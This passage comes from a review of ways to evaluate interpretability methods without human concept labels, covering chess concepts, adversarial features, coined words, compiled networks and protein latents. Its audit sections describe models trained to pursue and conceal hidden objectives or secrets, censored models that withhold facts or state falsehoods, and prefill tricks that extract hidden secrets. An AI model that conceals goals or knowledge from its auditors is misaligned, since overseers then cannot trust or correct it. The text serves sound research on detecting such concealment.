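All four improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth player's gain amounts to one puzzle. The puzzles before and after may also have differed in difficulty. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so some of the gain may come from the players getting used to its style.

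The "superhuman" concepts were related to familiar human ones. One involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In a line illustrating it, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop to gain a lasting positional advantage. A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards. When Schut and colleagues related the concept to labelled ones, its strongest links were to "space" and "recapture", which every strong player knows. They suspect that AlphaZero mainly weighs familiar ideas differently, giving less importance to material and more to space and active pieces.

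This is good evidence that a model can have concepts missing from any list of human labels, and that people can learn some of them by building on concepts they already have. It can't show how many of the model's concepts people are unable to learn, because the researchers kept only teachable ones. The rejected candidates may include noise and patterns that apply to a single position, as well as concepts that are too hard to teach.

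### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Image classifiers provide evidence of a stranger kind of concept. Researchers already knew that tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a network mislabel it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes alter real patterns in the data that help classify ordinary photographs.

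They define a feature as any function *f* that gives each image *x* a number. With the correct label *y* written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change δ:

useful: E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robust: E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose *y* · *f*(*x*) averages 0.3, but invisible changes to the inputs can bring that average as low as −0.2. The feature is useful on unchanged inputs, but in the worst case it points to the wrong label on average. Ilyas and colleagues call this a non-robust feature.

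To test whether such features are enough to classify images, they built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They might take a photograph of a dog, for example, alter it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and label it "cat". A person would still see a dog. They altered a whole dataset this way, choosing the new labels at random, and trained a new network on it. The new network then classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. Nothing visible connected the training images with their labels, so the network must have learned from patterns that people can't see.

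In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every dog was labeled "cat". Visible dog features therefore predicted "cat" during training and would mislead the network on real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes that networks could still learn the invisible features. It also argues that some adversarial images use no such features and only exploit blind spots in one particular network.

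People may be able to perceive some of these features, at least partly. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) discusses experiments in which people agreed with a network's labels for certain adversarial images more often than chance. Buckner asks whether such predictive patterns are genuine features of the world or artifacts. For grading, it matters more that networks rely on these patterns and that no list of labelled concepts includes them.

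Ilyas and colleagues also expect independently trained networks to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why the same invisible change often fools several networks. If so, models can come to share concepts that people don't have. Ilyas and colleagues also warn that when an explanation method is designed to produce patterns that make sense to people, it hides features the network uses. In their view, explanations can be both faithful and meaningful to people only if we change how the network learns.

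### New words for machine concepts

People could coin words for concepts they lack. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose new words for teaching human concepts to models and for naming models' concepts for people. They expect the gap between the two vocabularies to widen as machines become more capable. They also hope that new words will make researchers more careful. A researcher who calls a unit the "sentiment neuron" tends to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. Using a label such as "sentiment-M" for the machine's version is a reminder that it may not.

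Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's vector. To capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer, they had the model rate several of its answers to each question, then trained the new word to produce the highest-rated ones. Gemma's average rating was 3.8 out of 5 when they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for answers that were extremely "not good". The word captured some of the model's preference, but the difference is modest.

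Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B. They trained words for seven behaviours and measured how far each word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the examples it had learned from:

share of gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of the examples − normal score)

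They also asked the model what each word meant, then put its description or a one-word synonym into the prompt in place of the new word.

| Behaviour | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma could often describe a word well enough to reproduce its effect, even though it had never seen a definition. But a description can work even if people would not recognise it. Gemma described the word for wrong answers as meaning incomplete or incoherent answers, and this inaccurate description produced more wrong answers than the word itself. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, it gave the synonym "lack", which Hewitt and colleagues call a machine-only synonym. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced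 the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4.

All seven behaviours are human concepts that the researchers chose, so these results mainly show that new words can teach a model what people mean. There is less evidence that new words can teach people a model's concepts. One further experiment came closer, with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability, but people can use such a word without understanding it. A name makes a long explanation easier to refer to, but somebody still has to learn the explanation, as the grandmasters did with puzzles.

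### What each outcome would mean for a benchmark

A benchmark of human labels may contain concepts that stand in quite different relations to the model's own:

| The model's relation to the labelled concept | A high score | A low score |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same concept | What a sound method should get | Suggests a fault in the method or the labels |
| Has concepts that translate into it in a few steps | The method could express the translation | The method may be too simple, like linear probes for "black" in Othello |
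| Has concepts that translate into it only by a long route | The probe may have learned the concept from the labels, or imitate people's judgements | Doesn't show that the information is missing |
| Has nothing that determines it | The probe relies on something that correlates with the label | The correct result |

For language models and everyday categories, the evidence mostly supports the first two rows, with some splitting and merging. The third row is the case Christiano and colleagues fear, but no experiment here has established that it describes a real model. It would also be the hardest to recognise, because simple probes would fail, suggesting that the concept is absent, while powerful ones would succeed, suggesting that it is present.

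A benchmark of human-defined categories doesn't test for concepts that the model has but people have never labelled, so a method gets the same score whether or not it finds them. If an image network classified dogs partly by patterns people can't see, a method that found only ears and tails could still get a perfect score on a benchmark of animal parts.

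## What can be used besides human categories?

Researchers have four main ways to grade an interpretability method without a list of labelled concepts. They can build a network whose computation they already know, test whether the method uncovers something a model is hiding, ask people to recognise a latent's pattern without naming it, or use the method to generate concepts and check them against outside evidence. All four still involve human categories, but at different points.

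### Networks with a known program

*Tracr* is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, use the example of a program that computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". It first sets a variable called *is_x* to 1 for every "x" and 0 for everything else, then averages *is_x* over all positions up to the current one:

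| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *is_x* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Of the 14 entries in the compiled network's activations, twelve hold the input, one holds *is_x* and one holds the share. An evaluator can therefore look up whether a method has found the right variable in the right place, which is impossible in a network that learned its own features.

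Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature has its own entries, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. They therefore trained more realistic networks to carry out known programs. During training, they run the program on one input but give one variable the value it would have for another input. They make the same swap in the part of the network assigned to that variable, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. For example, if the input is "xacx" and *is_x* comes from "xxcx", the output should be 1, 1, 2/3, 3/4. A second penalty applies if a swap in an unassigned part of the network changes the output. Without this penalty, unassigned parts also influenced the output.

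Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the collection's 86 networks to compare five methods for finding which connections carry out a task. A method called ACDC, which intervenes on the network, did significantly better than one called subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which used circuits people had worked out by hand, found the two about equal.

Some of this difference may come from how the networks were made. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and these networks had unusually small ones, perhaps because training continued until they matched the programs perfectly. Setting unassigned parts to zero also changed the output, so the known program may not fully describe what the networks do.

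These networks can't yet replace labels for grading sparse autoencoders. Each performs one small task, so it has too few features for a meaningful test. The training also assigns each variable to a whole component, not to a direction within it.

The variables in a known program are human categories too, since each program is written in terms people can read. Testing a method on such a program can show that it misses a category the network certainly has, but not how it would handle a category nobody would have thought to program. SynthSAEBench's artificial features avoid this restriction, but no network computes with them.

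### Secrets planted in a model

Another option is to train a full-sized language model to hide something and test whether a method helps an auditor discover it. In 2025, Marks and others did this with a hidden objective, which they trained a model to pursue and conceal. Cywiński and colleagues used the same kind of audit for three smaller secrets:

| Secret | How the model uses it | What the auditor must do |
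|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gives hints about it | Name the word in one guess |
| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Follows it | Describe it in up to five guesses |
| The user's gender | Adapts its advice | Choose male or female |

The auditor is a smaller language model. As a baseline, the researchers measure how well it does with only a prompt and the audited model's response. They then add the output of an interpretability tool, such as descriptions of the active latents, and measure the improvement.

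Sparse autoencoders and other tools that use activations raised the auditor's success above the baseline in most settings when the prompts were ordinary questions. As a control, the researchers applied the same tools to the original model, which had no secret. This didn't help the auditor, except slightly with the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The useful information therefore came mostly from what the secret-keeping model had learned in training.

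Simple tricks with text worked better when the auditor asked for the secret directly. One began the model's answer with "My secret is:" and let the model continue. Another had the model write the user's next message, in which the user guesses the secret. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though no method did well on the secret word. Tools that use activations also beat the baseline for the instruction and gender, but by less.

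Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without internally retrieving the secret. If so, a method that finds no trace of "gold" in the activations during a refusal may be reading them correctly. The audit still counts this as a failure because it grades the method on what the model knows rather than what it represents at that moment.

Planting a secret can also make it too easy to find. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversations. The secret strongly affected the activations in general, so tools that use activations looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as many unrelated examples.

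### Knowledge that a model withholds

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) study Chinese models rather than planting secrets in models themselves. The Chinese models often refuse to discuss politically sensitive events or make false claims about them. They occasionally answer the same questions correctly, so they must have at least some of the relevant knowledge.

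The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that good answers could contain. The facts come from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model. Each fact had to appear in at least three of that model's 20 answers to a question, and a second model checked it.

The smaller of the two main models, with 8 billion parameters, revealed 26% of the facts across ten ordinary answers per question. After the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, the figure rose to 73%. The training examples contained none of the sensitive facts, so the model must already have known the ones it revealed. It may be withholding the remaining 27%, or it may never have learned them.

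Casademunt and colleagues also tested methods for detecting false answers. The simplest was to show the model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. Linear probes did about as well on the 8-billion-parameter model but worse on the 32-billion-parameter one. The team trained the probes on pairs of identical statements about subjects unrelated to the censored facts, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to be inaccurate. They found no evidence that sparse autoencoders help uncover the censored facts, since most of the latents the researchers examined simply reflected the words in the text.

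A method that ranks high on secrets planted by researchers may not rank high on knowledge that a model withholds for other reasons. Having the model write the user's next message was among the best methods in the earlier experiments, but it made the censored models' answers less honest than the baseline.

Both kinds of test grade a method by the information it recovers, regardless of how it recovers it. An auditor who gets a secret by starting a sentence for the model to finish learns that the model contains the secret, but not how the model represents it. People must also be able to write down the right answer, as they can with the quirky models, so these tests can't include information that only the model has, such as the undetectable tampering in the SmartVault.

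### Recognising a pattern without naming it

A latent may have a clear pattern that is hard to put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, consider a latent interpretable if a person can tell intuitively where it will fire. They test this with a task called intruder detection:

1. Choose four short passages on which the latent fires with similar strength, and one on which it doesn't fire.
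2. Highlight the tokens where the latent fires. In the fifth passage, highlight random tokens instead.
3. Shuffle the passages and ask a person or a language model to pick the odd one out.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model. They averaged 65%, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the latent fired most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents correlated with theirs at 0.85, so a language model can do most of this work in place of people.

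The task can also test whether a latent means the same thing at every activation strength. In this version, the latent fires on all five passages, but much more weakly or strongly on one. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, a Llama model found the odd one 51% of the time, so weak and strong activations must often differ in content. A one-sentence description would probably miss that difference.

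Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper measure that needs no large language model. A small network turns each passage into a vector, and the score depends on whether passages that activate the latent are more similar to each other than to the rest:

Δ = average similarity to activating passages − average similarity to other passages

Here Δ is for a new passage on which the latent fires, and it should be positive. The resulting scores correlated with human performance on the intruder task at only 0.48, probably because the small network is not very sensitive to which tokens are highlighted.

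Intruder detection needs no list of concepts or vocabulary, but it still depends on what people can recognise. Paulo and Belrose treat human judgement as the gold standard and accept a language model's scores only if those scores match it. A latent for a pattern that people can't perceive, like the ones Ilyas and colleagues found in images, would score about 20%, the same as a latent with no pattern. A latent that fires on a single word would be very easy to recognise. Autoencoders trained on random networks have many such latents, so a high score probably doesn't show that the network learned anything.

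A test's design can also give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found this problem in a common form of description scoring. A language model gets a description of a latent and passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. In stored tests of GPT-2 latents, passages that activated the latent had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that used only the number of marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that judged the descriptions averaged 0.838.

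The rule had one advantage, because Chen gave it the number of marks in the non-activating passages. A rule without this information still scored 0.902 on new latents, against 0.844 for the language models. Chen found no sign that the language models used the shortcut and doesn't conclude that published rankings are wrong. But readers can learn little about a description from the level of such a score unless researchers also report the best score possible without reading the description. In the intruder task, the odd passage has about as many highlights as the others do on average, which should make counting much less useful.

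### Letting the method propose the concepts

Labels and planted secrets both require an evaluator who knows in advance what a method should find. *Position* argues that this is the wrong way to judge sparse autoencoders, because their strength is finding concepts that nobody specified. The paper contrasts tasks where the concept is given, such as "Does this text mention dogs?", with tasks where the concept has to be found, such as "What makes people click on a headline?"

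Autoencoders have mostly disappointed on the first kind. Besides the probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues, the paper discusses a comparison on 500 concepts in which four simpler methods detected concepts better than autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. One reason may be that latents describe an imperfect reconstruction, which contains less information than the original activations.

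For the second kind of task, the paper describes a method that generates hypotheses about headlines:

1. Train an autoencoder on vectors that represent the headlines.
2. Select the latents that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each one, which gives a hypothesis such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks".
4. Label headlines for surprise without using the autoencoder, and test whether the hypothesis is true.

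This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an autoencoder, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The last step makes an unreliable latent less of a problem. Even if the latent misses half of the surprising headlines, the new labels will still include them.

The distinction explains why the same tool can do badly on one task and well on another, but it helps less with grading methods without human categories. In this paper, "unknown" means that the researcher couldn't have said beforehand which concept would answer the question, though the concept itself may be a familiar one, such as surprise. The third step loses any latent that nobody can describe. The final check can expose false discoveries, but it can't show how much the method missed.

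Such a check also tests a claim about headlines rather than about the network, because surprise might predict clicks even if the latent tracked something slightly different. Testing a claim about the network requires intervening on it. In the paper's example, a model wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active after the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Researchers then intervened on the model to confirm this.

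### Latents that found gaps in a protein database

Biologists have annotated many proteins, which are chains of amino acids, in public databases, so researchers can look up what a latent responds to. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns to predict hidden amino acids much as BERT predicts hidden words. They compared the latents with 433 annotated concepts in Swiss-Prot, a reviewed protein database.

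An ordinary F1 score would have missed many of the matches. For example, one latent fires on two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long, in the test set and nowhere else. Because it fires on so little of the domain, its recall is 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore count a domain as found if the latent fires anywhere in it, which raises both figures to 1.

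With this rule, up to 2,548 latents per layer matched an annotation with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 of the network's own neurons. When the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights, no latents matched biological concepts, but hundreds matched single amino acids. The lenient rule therefore didn't make it easy to match complex concepts by chance.

Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the labels. One latent fires on a particular amino acid in a short pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, another database, and found a reference to a Nudix motif. Another latent led them to a missing label for the peptidase S1 domain, which outside databases also confirmed.

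An evaluator who relied on Swiss-Prot alone would have counted both as false positives and lowered the latents' scores. But these two cases don't show what share of all false positives are really missing labels, so an evaluator needs separate evidence for each error before attributing it to an incomplete database. Another latent suggested binding sites that no database lists, and Simon and Zou say these need further validation.

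The confirmed discoveries were also new examples of known categories, because another database can confirm only what somebody has already catalogued. Fewer than 20% of the latents matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and some of the rest may represent biology that nobody has described. The catalogues are also small. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a database of short functional motifs contained only about 350 in 2025.

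Confirming a new category would take an experiment on the proteins, and somebody would have to interpret the latent first. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* reports latents that point to previously uncharacterised amino acids that may keep small antibodies stable at high temperatures. Interpreting such latents still relied heavily on experts examining them by hand.

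### Labels as a partial check

Every alternative depends on human judgement somewhere, so it may be better to limit the role of labels than to abandon them. Rocchi and colleagues propose a "partial sanity check" that does this by testing only whether a few latents together can rebuild the directions of expected concepts.

The restriction to a few latents matters because, without it, a large dictionary can rebuild every direction in a space with many dimensions, meaningful or not. Three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can do the same in two dimensions, since adding them in different positive amounts can reach any point in the plane. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also measure how many latents each concept takes and whether those latents fire on the right images, and they argue that none of their measures is enough alone. Moderately sparse dictionaries did best.

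Used this way, labels can provide stronger evidence against a dictionary than for it, because an autoencoder that finds the expected concepts still has thousands of untested latents. Using the check to choose a dictionary's size or sparsity, as Rocchi and colleagues suggest, gives the labels a larger role, because researchers then favour dictionaries that resemble the labels.

The expected directions also need checking, since they come from concept bottleneck models. Saralajew and colleagues found that such a model often used a bird's head to predict attributes of its body. An autoencoder that failed to rebuild that model's direction for "spotted belly" might be right, because the direction may track the head instead of the belly.

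A mathematical proof could make labels less necessary by ruling out rival dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) give such a proof for the method they present in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. The method learns from the difference between the activations for two texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", without being told what changed. They prove that it recovers the changed concepts, apart from their order and scale, if the model represents concepts linearly, no more concepts vary than the activation has entries, and no two concepts always change together. Ordinary sparse autoencoders have no such guarantee. It is still uncertain whether a real model meets these conditions, and people still influence the result by choosing which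 texts to pair.

The table compares these yardsticks.

| Yardstick | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a known program | Whether a method finds the parts that carry out a known computation | Whether it works on large networks that learned their own categories |
| Planted secret | Whether a method helps an auditor recover a particular piece of information | How the model represents it, or whether the method works on secrets nobody planted |
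| Knowledge a model withholds | Whether a method reveals more than ordinary questions do | Whether a fact that stays hidden is one the model knows |
| Intruder detection | Whether people can recognise where a latent fires | Whether the network uses the latent, or whether an unrecognisable latent is meaningless |
| Discovery with an outside check | Whether a proposed concept holds up, even if the original labels missed it | How many concepts the method failed to find |
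| Labels as a partial check | Whether a method misses concepts there was good reason to expect | Whether its other latents are correct |
| Proof of recovery | That a method finds the true concepts if its assumptions hold | Whether a real network meets those assumptions |
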